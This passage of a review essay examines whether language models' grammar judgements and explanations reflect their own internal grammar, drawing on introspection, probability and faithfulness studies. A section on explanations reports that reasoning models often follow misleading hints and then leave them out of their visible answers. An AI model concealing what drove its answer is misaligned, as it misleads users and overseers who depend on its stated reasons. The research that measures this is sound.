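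The team used eight prompts. Five showed both sentences and asked which was a better English sentence, which was grammatically correct, which was more acceptable, which "you" were more likely to produce, and which "you, as a large language model" were more likely to produce. The other three showed one sentence at a time and asked whether it was grammatical, whether it was acceptable and whether the model would produce it. For these three, V compares the answers for the two sentences. Every prompt ended with "My answer is", so the next token was probably the answer.

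### Why the comparison needs a near-identical model

If model A's verdicts report A's own grammar, V for A should correlate more strongly with D for A than with D for another model B across the sentence pairs. But a stronger correlation is weak evidence if A and B are very different. Suppose A learned mostly from British text and B from American text. A's verdicts and probabilities will both favour British usage, so A's verdicts will match A's probabilities better than B's. A could produce this pattern without any access to its own state, because the same text shaped both its probabilities and the facts it learned about English.

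The best comparison is therefore with a model that had the same training. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes in versions that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the random parts of training. These versions learned from the same text in a different order, so they share nearly everything, including any bias in the text, but their internal states are not identical. If A's verdicts still predicted A's probabilities better than those of another version, the verdicts would have to contain information specific to A.

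Song and colleagues ranked all pairs of models by similarity. A model paired with itself came first, then models that differed only in seed, the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, other members of the same family, and unrelated models. They also measured similarity directly, by correlating D for A with D for B. In the main analysis they kept only the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because sentence pairs that every model gets right can't show whether a model's verdicts reflect its own grammar better than another model's.

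### No advantage for the model itself

All 21 models beat chance with both methods and every prompt, so they had not simply failed to understand the questions. Yet the preferred sentence often differed between the two methods, with a kappa of only about 0.25. On the 294 contested pairs, the correlation between V and D never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model.

A model's verdicts correlated with its own probabilities about as strongly as with those of models that differed only in random seed, its base or tuned counterpart, or other members of its family. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by 0.03. The verdicts therefore contain some information about how models write, but most of it applies to many models.

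After the team adjusted for the models' measured similarity, a model's correlation with itself was slightly lower than expected. A straight line fitted to all the pairs may overshoot at the end of the scale, where a model's similarity to itself is exactly 1, so the result probably doesn't mean that models report on themselves less accurately than on others. In a separate analysis of the largest models, none of the comparisons on the contested sentence pairs was significant.

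The OLMo models allow the closest comparison. Three versions had 7 billion parameters and three had 13 billion, and those of the same size differed only in seed. Each size also had a final version with averaged weights. The table shows how well the models' answers predicted their own probabilities and those of the other OLMo models. The last four rows come from a second experiment, in which the models chose between two words to finish a text.

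| Material | Correlation with another OLMo model's probabilities | Correlation with the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 contested pairs | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News sentences | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of the differences is significant. The second experiment addressed the possibility that judging grammar requires unusually sophisticated introspection. It asked the models only which of two words better continued a text, since language models choose the next word all the time. For the Wikipedia and news texts, one word was clearly right. For example, the choices for continuing "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their" were "base" and "untrained". When a correct answer exists, all good models will agree on it, and that alone will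 make each model's verdicts predict the other models' probabilities.

The nonsense sentences and random words remove this overlap. They have no correct continuation, so they were the best test of whether a model could consult its own preferences. The models' answers to the questions about this material were close to random. A model's answers again matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to the other models would predict.

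### What the null result rules out

The experiment gives strong evidence that verdicts don't faithfully report a model's sentence probabilities, since the two scores don't correlate strongly within a model. The evidence against a weaker link is less firm, because comparing a model with a near-identical one makes it hard to detect any advantage of the model's own probabilities in predicting its verdicts.

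A short calculation illustrates the problem. If A's verdicts are connected to B's probabilities only through A's own probabilities, then:

r(V of A, D of B) = r(V of A, D of A) × r(D of A, D of B)

Suppose model A's verdicts correlate with its own probabilities at 0.36, and its probabilities correlate with a sibling model's at 0.95. The expected correlation between A's verdicts and the sibling's probabilities is 0.36 × 0.95, or about 0.34. The advantage of A's own probabilities is less than 0.02, even though its verdicts depend entirely on its own state and random noise. An advantage would be more convincing if the two models were more alike, but it would also be smaller.

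The seed comparison also used only base models with at most 13 billion parameters. Models of this size are generally less accurate when asked about grammar than when assessed by their probabilities, so they are poor candidates for introspection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) describes the result as a failure of "some (smaller) models", which fits the seed comparison, but the wider test included models with up to 405 billion parameters. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models, which they could not test, might behave differently. They also averaged their correlations over all eight prompts, so the results don't show whether the prompts about what "you" would produce worked better than the others.

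A more basic difficulty is that a model could consult its own grammar and still show no advantage. If two models, A and B, have both learned subject-verb agreement and each consults its own knowledge when asked, A's verdicts on agreement will predict B's probabilities as well as they predict A's, because the two have learned the same thing. In the same way, one English speaker's rejection of "The cats annoys Tim" predicts other speakers' judgements as well as that speaker's own. A model's access to its own grammar could show up only where its grammar differs from the other model's.

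Song and colleagues conclude that models' explicit knowledge about language is dissociated from the implicit knowledge they use to generate text. The weak agreement between models' answers and their probabilities supports this better than the lack of a self-prediction advantage does. But agreement could be weak even if both draw on the same knowledge, because probabilities also reflect how likely a message is, and answers also depend on how a model interprets the question.

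The conclusion also assumes that sentence probability accurately measures a model's grammatical knowledge. Wang and colleagues found a signal of grammaticality in models' hidden states that correlates only weakly or moderately with probability. Verdicts could draw on that signal and still fail Song and colleagues' test, which compared them only with probabilities. Comparing a model's verdicts with such a signal from its own hidden states, and from those of a sibling model, would show whether probability was the wrong measure.

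### Comprehension and production

Pasternak offers two interpretations of verdicts that are accurate but not introspective. The first is that a model knows grammar as a set of facts, the way it knows a bread recipe or a chess opening. Probabilities would then be the better indicator of linguistic competence, and accurate verdicts would be weak evidence of it. The second is that a model uses different knowledge to interpret text it receives than to generate its own. In Pasternak's deliberately loose analogy with people, a verdict tests comprehension and a probability tests production. On this interpretation, neither would be the single correct measure of what the model knows.

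The comprehension interpretation fits Pasternak's results on stress, where odd typography hurt probabilities more than forced choices. It also fits Li and Kim's finding that an error shows up in the hidden states only after the model has processed the wrong word. That word's probability comes from the state just before it, so a model reading a sentence can have information about an error that it lacked when it assigned the wrong word a probability.

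But reading and writing are less separate in a language model than in people. The model uses the same parameters for both, and it computes the probability of each word from the words it has already read. To assign "likes" a low probability after "These dogs", it must have processed "dogs" as plural. Only a verdict requires the model to interpret an instruction and give an answer, and this may be what separates it from a probability, rather than a difference between reading and writing.

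A model can also overlook a grammatical error because it has found a sensible meaning for the sentence. *Explain-then-Process* gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet compared two sentences about a popsicle that Danielle admires. The word "ever" was grammatical in just one of them, because of where "only" appeared. Sonnet restated the ungrammatical sentence as "A popsicle freezes only if Danielle, and no one else, admires it", judged both sentences grammatical and preferred the ungrammatical one.

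Pasternak's two interpretations lead to different predictions, but existing results don't settle which is right. If verdicts rest on facts from books, they should be most accurate for rules that many books explain and poor for patterns that nobody has described. If they rest on comprehension, written descriptions should matter less. Pasternak's random symbols only begin to test this, because no grammar book explains what "$:#book#:$" means. Several larger models still did well in the forced choice, which suggests that they did more than recall stated rules. But they could have recognised the symbols as emphasis and then applied a rule they had read about stress.

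### Models that predict their own behaviour

Other experiments have found more favourable evidence of self-knowledge, mostly after special training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict features of their own output, such as the second character of their reply to a given prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. Binder and colleagues infer that Llama had information about itself that those records did not contain.

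This doesn't conflict directly with the grammar results. Before the training, the models were close to a baseline that requires no self-knowledge, and afterwards they still failed on long outputs. Song and colleagues also object that Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, so GPT-4o's lower score may show only that it is bad at imitating Llama. They also question an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure computer code and found that the models then described their code as insecure, because earlier training text may have linked such code with such descriptions.

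Guo, Ruis and colleagues, in *Introspective Coupling*, come closer to meeting the objection about dissimilar models. They trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations often matched the trained model's own current behaviour better than that of the model it was supposed to explain, but only while the training explanations remained close enough to the trained model's behaviour. A model can thus describe itself better than it describes a similar one, but it may need training to do so, and the models Song and colleagues tested had no such training.

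Without such training, the evidence is weaker. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked large commercial and open models to name the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in a reply they had not yet written. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, and scores ranged from 38% to 60%. Across this and three other tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The word task is close to the grammar experiment, since it also concerns what a model would write. But the other models, many of them from different developers, may have guessed the words poorly because they write in a different style.

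*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* examines a case where a model seems to know its own state but could have inferred it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked two GPT and two Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than chance or than they judged that of other models. The study extends the search for privileged self-access to closed models, but temperature is an unfavourable test because the software applies it outside the model, so the model could detect it only from the text.

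The team proposes a practical standard, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who reports a fever after reading a thermometer has not introspected, because a nurse could have read it too. By this standard, a model's verdict counts as introspective only if a researcher can learn more about that model from it than from another model's verdict.

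### Tampering with the internal state

A researcher can also change a model's internal state and see whether its answers change. Lindsey (2026) did this with several versions of Anthropic's Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In the experiment closest to language, Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in an unrelated answer, such as "bread", in the model's place. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually answered that the word was an accident. It gave this answer less often when Lindsey added the internal pattern for "bread" to its processing of the earlier sentence. Adding the pattern for a different word, or adding the right one after the answer, did not have this effect.

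The answer therefore depended partly on the model's earlier internal state, and the visible text alone can't explain the change. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. In a related experiment, the best models noticed and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time. Nobody has run an equivalent experiment for grammar.

Even a positive result would not settle whether the model introspects. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that strict introspection has two requirements. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and the model must represent something about those states, for example that its answer was a guess. They point out that a model also uses hidden states when it classifies a film review as positive, yet nobody would say that it introspects about its feelings. When judging a sentence,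 the model may likewise reach a state that differs for good and bad grammar and answer "no" without representing anything about itself.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether models that detect tampering with their internal state can distinguish it from manipulation through the prompt. They added trials in which they left the internal state alone but used a prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported tampering in these trials too, and they still couldn't separate the two cases when given a third option for manipulation through the prompt. The models may have been responding to anything unusual. A model could likewise reject an ungrammatical sentence because it is unusual, which would explain some correct verdicts and also some rejections of sentences that are grammatical but odd.

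### What human speakers report

The comparison with people depends on what a speaker's judgement is. Song and colleagues call acceptability judgements a long-established use of introspection, which can reveal speakers' implicit knowledge of rules. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the traditional philosophical view that people have immediate and privileged access to their own mental states, and notes that other accounts doubt that this access is either immediate or privileged. Nisbett and Wilson argued against such access in 1977, and Singh and colleagues cite their work as evidence that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. Singh and colleagues also cite later findings that people's sense of how well they will remember something can be based on familiarity.

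These doubts are a serious problem when a speaker explains why a sentence is bad, but less so when the speaker only says that it sounds wrong. If acceptability is a perception, as Sprouse and colleagues hold, a speaker who rejects "The cats annoys Tim" is reporting a reaction to the sentence. The linguist then infers a rule from many such reactions. This works even if speakers can't inspect their own rules, as long as the grammar they use to speak and understand also causes the reaction.

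A model's verdict likewise doesn't have to be a report about itself to be evidence about its grammar, as long as that grammar helps to cause the verdict. Song and colleagues found that verdicts and probabilities agree only weakly, which makes this link doubtful but doesn't rule it out. Linguists have better reason to assume the link in people, who form judgements about their native language without having read a grammar of it. A chatbot's training text includes grammars and linguists' published judgements.

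People might not pass the strict test either. A fair equivalent would be to check whether a speaker's judgements predict their own usage better than that of someone with the same dialect and education. Most sentences would show no difference, because the two would speak alike. The test would be informative only where speakers differ, such as in using "themselves" for one person. Even then, a speaker who regularly uses the word that way might reject it in a test because they learned at school that it is wrong. Human verdicts can therefore also mix a speaker's own grammar with what others consider correct.

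## Can the explanation that comes with a verdict be trusted?

Recent models usually explain common grammar errors correctly, but their explanations are weak evidence of how they reached a verdict. Suppose a chatbot rejects "The cats annoys Tim" and adds that a plural subject needs a plural verb. The rule is correct and supports the verdict, but the model might have rejected the sentence for another reason, such as the user mentioning that a teacher had marked it wrong. An explanation can also state a false rule or support a different verdict from the one given. A reader with a good grammar book can often detect those two problems, but only an experiment can show what produced the verdict.

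### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. In one prompt, they asked the model to judge 16 sentences and explain which rules each one followed or broke. It rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences, but also three of the five grammatical ones. The researchers ran every prompt three more times and got similar results.

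The model correctly accepted "Jimmy expected Saul to win himself", explaining that Saul was expected to win on his own. Murphy and colleagues consider this explanation wrong, because in their analysis "himself" is what Saul wins, for example a painting of himself. The example is debatable, because "himself" can also be used for emphasis, as in "Saul won it himself". In another task the model rejected "Not three students arrived", explaining that it was "odd and ungrammatical", which repeats the verdict without giving a reason.

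Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes give a clearer example in *Large linguistic models* (2023, revised in 2025 to cover newer models). They asked four models whether "Eliza wanted her cast out" was ambiguous. It is, because Eliza may want a plaster cast removed or a woman expelled. All four models answered that it was, but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 each described the expulsion twice and missed the plaster cast.

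All 30 sentences in this task were ambiguous, and the models nearly always said so. They also had to draw a tree diagram of each reading, showing how the words group into phrases. These diagrams were the only real test of whether a model had found both readings, since always answering "yes" would have given a model a perfect score on the verdicts. OpenAI's o1 drew the diagrams correctly for 63% of the sentences, and no other model exceeded 33%.

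### Reasons that do not fit the verdict or the sentence

Murphy and colleagues also had o3-mini-high sort 24 sentences into four levels, from "wholly unacceptable" to "acceptable". It rated two sentences "acceptable" but described them as "odd" and "unexpected", although "partially acceptable" was an option. Since the prompt asked about acceptability, the descriptions contradict the verdicts. Of the ten sentences that linguists had marked as partially acceptable, the model put only one in that level.

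An explanation can also match the verdict but misdescribe the sentence. "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" has no verb for "the nurse". The model accepted it, and when Murphy and colleagues asked for a tree diagram, it added a second "met". Claude Sonnet made a similar mistake when it restated the sentence about the popsicle. Even a reader who does not know the rule can find such errors by comparing the explanation with the original sentence word by word.

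### Disagreement about the right explanation

Scoring explanations requires an answer key, which can be as disputed as the key for verdicts. Murphy and colleagues treat "John likes Mary's picture of himself" as grammatical, but o3-mini-high rejected it because John is "too far removed" from "himself". They count this reason as an error. Many syntax textbooks also mark the sentence as ungrammatical, because a reflexive inside "Mary's picture of …" is supposed to refer to Mary, though many speakers accept it. The model's reason was vague, but its verdict matched those textbooks. Murphy and colleagues had no human judgements for comparison and describe their report as preliminary.

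Even specialists who share a set of categories often choose different explanations for the same error. *ArabiGEE* (Elhady, Kallas and colleagues, 2026) lists 324 explanations for errors in written Arabic. Two of the researchers who designed the list independently chose explanations for 1,000 pairs of misspelt or misused words and their corrections. They disagreed on 28% of the pairs. About 60% of the disagreements were oversights. In the rest, roughly 11% of all pairs, the two researchers interpreted the error differently.

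Explanations are hard to score partly because one correction can have several reasons. In the Arabic for "their friends came", the letter for a glottal stop takes a certain form because of the vowel "u". That vowel marks "friends" as nominative, which it is because it is the subject. An explanation that mentions only the spelling rule is true but incomplete, and scorers may disagree about whether to accept it.

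### Analyses of new sentences and invented languages

Beguš and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion than Murphy and colleagues. Beguš's team wrote 120 new test items, 30 for each of four tasks, so that models couldn't repeat published analyses. Three graduate students in linguistics graded the answers by majority vote. The table shows the share of correct answers on the hardest part of each task.

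| Task | o1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 0.63 | 0.33 or less |
| Draw a phrase nested in another of the same type | 0.87 | About 0.36 |
| Draw a sentence with a moved word, such as "When do you think she will arrive?" | 0.93 | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| State where a sound rule applies in an invented language | 0.63 | Below 0.14 |

The last task is the best evidence that a model can state a correct rule it has not read. Each invented language had 40 made-up words that followed one rule. In one language, consonants such as "f" and "s" were doubled between vowels, and o1 correctly described this rule. Beguš and colleagues speculate that o1 did better because it reasons before answering. But its training also differed from the other models', so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

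Murphy and colleagues dispute the favourable conclusion, partly because o3-mini-high failed on centre embedding, which o1 had handled well. But the two teams set different tasks. Beguš and colleagues gave o1 complete sentences to analyse, such as "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". Murphy and colleagues tested whether o3-mini-high would detect a missing verb, which people also tend to overlook.

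*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to several critics of language models, calls one of Murphy and colleagues' tests unreasonable. The test defines "glart" as both a noun for alien creatures and a verb meaning "please", and the model must decide whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. o3-mini-high wrongly answered yes. According to the reply, the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude gave excellent answers to the same prompt. This is only one of 26 prompts, but it is a reason not to assume that the other failures persist in current models.

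### Explanations for language learners

Most research on explanations concerns learners' errors. The model usually receives both the faulty sentence and a correction, so someone else has already supplied the verdict. The model only has to explain the change, and these studies test whether the rule it states is true.

*GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (Song, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), an early test, used sentences by learners of German. When the prompt contained a single solved example, GPT-4 mentioned only 60% of the corrections, and about a third of the changes it mentioned were not real. In one case it said that a word had moved when the word had not. The team then had a model list the individual changes and gave this list to GPT-4. Language teachers judged 93.9% of the German explanations correct, and 98.0% of those for Chinese. GPT-4 had therefore struggled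 mostly with identifying the changes. Results were worse in Bengali, where *How Ready Are Generative Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 35.9% of GPT-4's explanations were wrong.

Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026), in *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, tested newer models at Preply, an online tutoring company. GPT-5.4 and two much smaller models, which the team trained for the task, explained errors in transcripts of English lessons. GPT-5.5 judged 99.1% of GPT-5.4's explanations acceptable, compared with 94.9% and 93.9% for the small models. After two people reviewed these judgements, the figure was about 95% for all three models, with no significant differences. GPT-5.5 missed roughly four in five of GPT-5.4's unacceptable explanations, so asking a second chatbot is a poor way to check the first one's explanations.

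Finding the errors was harder than explaining them. On the same test set, GPT-5.4 matched the human annotators on the grammatical concept, the exact words and whether the use was correct in only 59% of cases. This measure is strict because it requires the exact words, but readers can still infer little from an overall explanation score about how often a model will notice an error.

An explanation can also show which standard a verdict follows. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, Šekrst and Kovačić (2026) gave six models a sentence beginning "Neither the results nor the methodology suggests". The verb should be "suggests" if it agrees with the nearer noun and "suggest" if it agrees with both nouns together. GPT-4o switched between the two forms when the researchers changed settings such as temperature, and it never mentioned the choice. GPT-5 chose "suggests" and stated the rule about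 the nearer noun, while Claude Opus 4.6 explained both rules. When a model states the rule it applied, a reader who prefers the other rule can disregard the verdict, even without knowing how the model arrived at it.

### Knowledge of less documented languages

Explanations are probably less reliable for languages with little written description. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, turned a database of 192 features in 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions, such as whether a language has separate words for "hand" and "arm". They told the models not to explain their answers. Averaged over the features, accuracy was 36.7% for GPT-4o, 26.5% for Llama 3.3 and 24.6% for Gemma 3, compared with 23.4% for guessing. Always choosing the most common answer for each feature would have scored 53.9%.

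These low scores make the models look worse than they are. The models had no information about which answer was most common in the database. Some questions also depended on the database's own categories. One required them to classify a language's set of consonants as "average" or "moderately large" without defining the boundary. Accuracy also differed greatly between languages. GPT-4o scored 69.8% for English but 27.8% for Imonda, a language of Papua New Guinea. Arčon and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of digital text and other resources available for a language. They tested no models from 2026, so current scores may be higher.

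### Whether the stated reason caused the verdict

If a model writes "No" and then a reason, the written reason can't have caused the "No", because it came later. The "No" does affect the reason, since the model continues from the text it has already written. If the software had sampled "Yes" instead, the model might have written an equally fluent defence of the sentence. When a model reasons before it answers, that reasoning can influence the verdict, but the short explanation the user sees may still differ from it.

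Researchers test such explanations by adding something to the prompt that changes the verdict, then checking whether the model mentions it. Suppose a model accepts a sentence when asked about it alone, but rejects it when the user adds "My teacher marked this as wrong". If the model then cites only an agreement rule, its explanation leaves out what changed the verdict, even if the rule is correct.

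Recent experiments of this kind used general knowledge and science questions instead of grammar. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on questions with misleading hints. In the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint, its reasoning and visible answer diverged 55.4% of the time, with rates from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the typical pattern, in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint but the visible answer omits it.

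The exact rates are uncertain, partly because some of the wrong answers may have matched the hint by coincidence, in which case there was no influence to report. The rates also depend on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic method classified 69.7% of the cases as faithful, meaning that the model acknowledged the hint, and another classified 82.6%. Models in every family acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. This is a concern for grammar questions because users often reveal which answer they expect.

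The closest evidence on grammar comes from *Explain-then-Process*, which tested how supplied rules affect verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each wrote explanations of the rules behind BLiMP's sentence pairs. On ellipsis, GPT-4o chose the right sentence 85.7% of the time when it reasoned without any explanation. Its accuracy rose to 92.0% with o1's explanations and fell to 59.3% with Sonnet's. Sonnet's own accuracy fell from 88.0% to 62.0% when it used the explanations it had written. A stated rule can therefore strongly influence a verdict, but this doesn't show that the rules models cite when none are supplied have the same influence.

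### Whether reasoning first improves the verdict

The same experiment compared verdicts with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows percentage accuracy on the English pairs. The supplied explanations came from o1.

| Model | Answer only | Reasoning | Explanation supplied | Explanation and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 72.5 | 78.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 61.2 | 72.0 | 67.3 | 86.5 |
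| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 84.9 | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8 | 80.3 | 92.2 | 95.2 |

Reasoning alone helped Haiku and GPT-4o, made little difference to Sonnet and hurt GPT-3.5. The researchers chose constructions on which GPT-4o did poorly without reasoning, so its gain may be larger than it would be on a random sample. All four models did best when they received an explanation of the relevant rule and reasoned about it. Reasoning seems to help models more reliably with applying a rule than with finding the right one.

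Reasoning had a small average effect across English, Chinese and Russian, raising the accuracy of the two larger models from 88.0% to 90.7% and that of three smaller ones from 75.0% to 76.2%. But it could change results sharply in either direction. On one type of Chinese question, Sonnet's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 100% while GPT-4o's fell from 92.7% to 82.7%. GPT-3.5 scored very low on these questions both with reasoning (16.7%) and without it (18.7%), so reasoning was hardly the cause. M-GATE's more recent models also usually did better with reasoning.

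No study appears to have tested directly whether reasoning makes grammar verdicts more stable. It may not, because the reasoning itself can vary between runs. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to "yes" in 70% of runs and "no" in 30%, and the final answer always agrees with the reasoning. Two runs will then disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Yet within each run, once the reasoning is written, the probability of the final answer will be close to 1. To measure stability, a researcher therefore has to repeat the reasoning as well as the final answer.

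*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined how much DeepSeek-R1 wrote before judging sentences. The model wrote more about comparative illusions and sentences that initially mislead readers, both of which people also find hard. But it often wrote roughly 1,000 tokens, and sometimes around 3,000, even for simple control sentences. English speakers can judge these without explicit analysis, so reasoning length is a poor guide to how difficult a sentence is for people.

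## How much evidence does a verdict give, and for which claim?

Researchers use verdicts to support four claims: that the sentence is ungrammatical, that the model has learned the rule, that the model judges as people do, and that the model knows its own grammar. The same verdict can be good evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another, because each claim requires ruling out a different alternative explanation. For example, a model that rejects "The cats annoys Tim" may have learned subject-verb agreement, or it may reject the sentence only because "cats annoys" is a rare sequence of words.

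### Whether the sentence is ungrammatical

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it turns up when a claim is true than when it is false. Multiplying the odds before the verdict by this ratio gives the odds after it:

odds of "ungrammatical" after a "no" = odds before × P("no" | ungrammatical) / P("no" | grammatical)

In the first large test, by Dentella and colleagues, davinci3 answered "yes" to about 94.7% of the grammatical sentences and 83.5% of the ungrammatical ones. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that a sentence is grammatical by 0.947/0.835, or 1.13. A "no" multiplies the odds that it is ungrammatical by 0.165/0.053, or about 3.1. If the odds were even beforehand, a "yes" raises the probability that the sentence is grammatical to 53%, and a "no" raises the probability that it is ungrammatical to 76%.

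The table repeats the calculation for two later models, using even odds and their published acceptance rates. Gemini's rates come from M-GATE, whose sentences were chosen to fool models.

| Model | Ratio for an acceptance | Grammatical if accepted | Ratio for a rejection | Ungrammatical if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci3 | 1.13 | 53% | 3.1 | 76% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 2.8 | 74% | 10.3 | 91% |
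| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 73% | 1.9 | 65% |

Davinci3 accepted nearly every sentence, so its acceptances are almost no evidence that a sentence is correct. On these hard sentences, Gemini rejected many correct ones along with the incorrect ones, so its acceptances are better evidence than its rejections. The ratios apply only to sentences like those in each test, and davinci3's ratio for a "no" is based on roughly 20 mistaken rejections.

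The odds before the verdict matter as much as the ratio. A linguist who is already 90% sure that a sentence is ungrammatical should be 89% sure after a "yes" from davinci3 and 97% sure after a "no". The typical error is to ignore both the prior odds and the ratio and treat any verdict as conclusive. A "no" also doesn't show why the model rejected the sentence. Asking about a matched grammatical sentence helps, because a model that rejects a sentence because of its meaning should reject both.

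### Repeated answers and published judgements

Ten answers to the same question are not independent evidence when they come from the same model judging the same sentence. If the model misclassifies a rare word as an error, it will tend to do so every time. If the answers were independent, ten "no" answers from davinci3, each multiplying the odds by 3.1, would multiply them by about 85,000 in total. At a temperature of zero, the second answer is a copy of the first and adds no evidence.

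Repeating a question helps remove stray answers when the software draws answers at random. In Dentella's test, whenever most of davinci3's ten answers about a sentence were "no", the sentence was ungrammatical. But the test had only 40 grammatical sentences, so the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as 7%. Ten answers give a precise measure of how a model responds to one sentence, but measuring how well its responses track grammar requires more sentences.

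Asking several models is better than asking one model repeatedly, but different models also share errors. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that models from one company share training text and tuning methods. When they stopped counting such models as separate evidence, two of their four main claims about how rewording affects models no longer held. Even models from different companies can make the same errors. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to choose the better sentence in 348 BLiMP pairs, each judged by about 20 people. The models caught 9%, 20% and 17%, respectively, of the pairs whose official label people did not support, and a majority vote caught 11%.

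Agreement with linguists is also weaker evidence if their papers were in the model's training data. Suppose a model judges unfamiliar sentences as well as ChatGPT-4 did, but recognises 80% of published examples and repeats the linguist's judgement on those. For a sentence marked as bad, it will answer "no" in 93.4% of cases if the linguist was right and in 81.3% if the linguist was wrong. The likelihood ratio falls from 10.3 to 1.15 because most "no" answers now repeat the judgement they were supposed to check.

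A model cannot recall a published asterisk for a new sentence, but it may have learned the linguist's general claim about the construction from the paper. Its verdict on the new sentence then shows that it can apply the claim, which may still be false. To check a disputed analysis, a linguist needs judgements from speakers who have not read about it.

### Whether the model has learned the rule

A correct verdict on a familiar kind of sentence is weak evidence of a rule, because simple word statistics can produce many of the same judgements. Jing, Kelly and Reitter (2019), in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?*, predicted native speakers' judgements of sentences taken from learners' essays. A model that used only four-word sequences, combined with a count of misspellings, reached a correlation of 0.528, compared with 0.527 for the neural models of the time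 and 0.46 for the average non-expert native speaker. If such a simple model passes a benchmark, a chatbot's success on it is no evidence of a rule. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a test in 33 languages, recommends running a simple model of this kind on every benchmark to find out how hard it is.

A sentence is informative when the rule and the word statistics predict different verdicts. "The key to the cabinets is rusty" contains the unusual sequence "cabinets is" but follows the rule. Made-up words are a stronger test, because nobody can have memorised their forms. In a wug test, participants put the right ending on such words. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compared models with 40 native speakers of each of four languages on a test of this kind. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how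 complex its grammar is. This suggests that what a model learns depends on how much text it has seen, whereas children also learn the endings of languages with few speakers.

Some researchers conclude from a model's correct verdicts on textbook examples that it has a grammatical rule, and others conclude from wrong verdicts that it doesn't. To support either conclusion, they need the model's verdicts on grammatical and ungrammatical versions of many new sentences, and preferably the probabilities it assigns to them.

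### Whether the model judges as people do

To show that a model judges sentences as people do, a researcher has to ask people the same questions. The most useful sentences are those on which people disagree with the answer key.

Which model looks most human can depend on the measure. Liu and Reiter correlated models' accuracy with people's across grammatical categories, which shows whether a model struggles with the same kinds of sentence as people do. With the longest prompt, the correlation was 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.79 for Claude and 0.63 for GPT-OSS. But GPT-OSS was much closer to people than Claude was on their other measure, which compares only the spread of scores. Neither ranking of these two models is secure, because with about a dozen categories the gap between 0.63 and 0.79 could be due to chance.

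A common mistake is to count a model's greater regularity as better performance. Ferrazzo (2025), in *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?*, gave GPT-4o-mini a task in which 34 Spanish-English bilinguals had chosen "el" or "la" before an English noun in a Spanish sentence. For nouns such as "movie", whose Spanish equivalent "película" is clearly feminine, people chose "la" 55% of the time and the model 88%. The study was about what bilinguals say, so the 33-point gap is the model's error, although Ferrazzo writes that the model outperformed the participants.

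### Whether the model knows its own grammar

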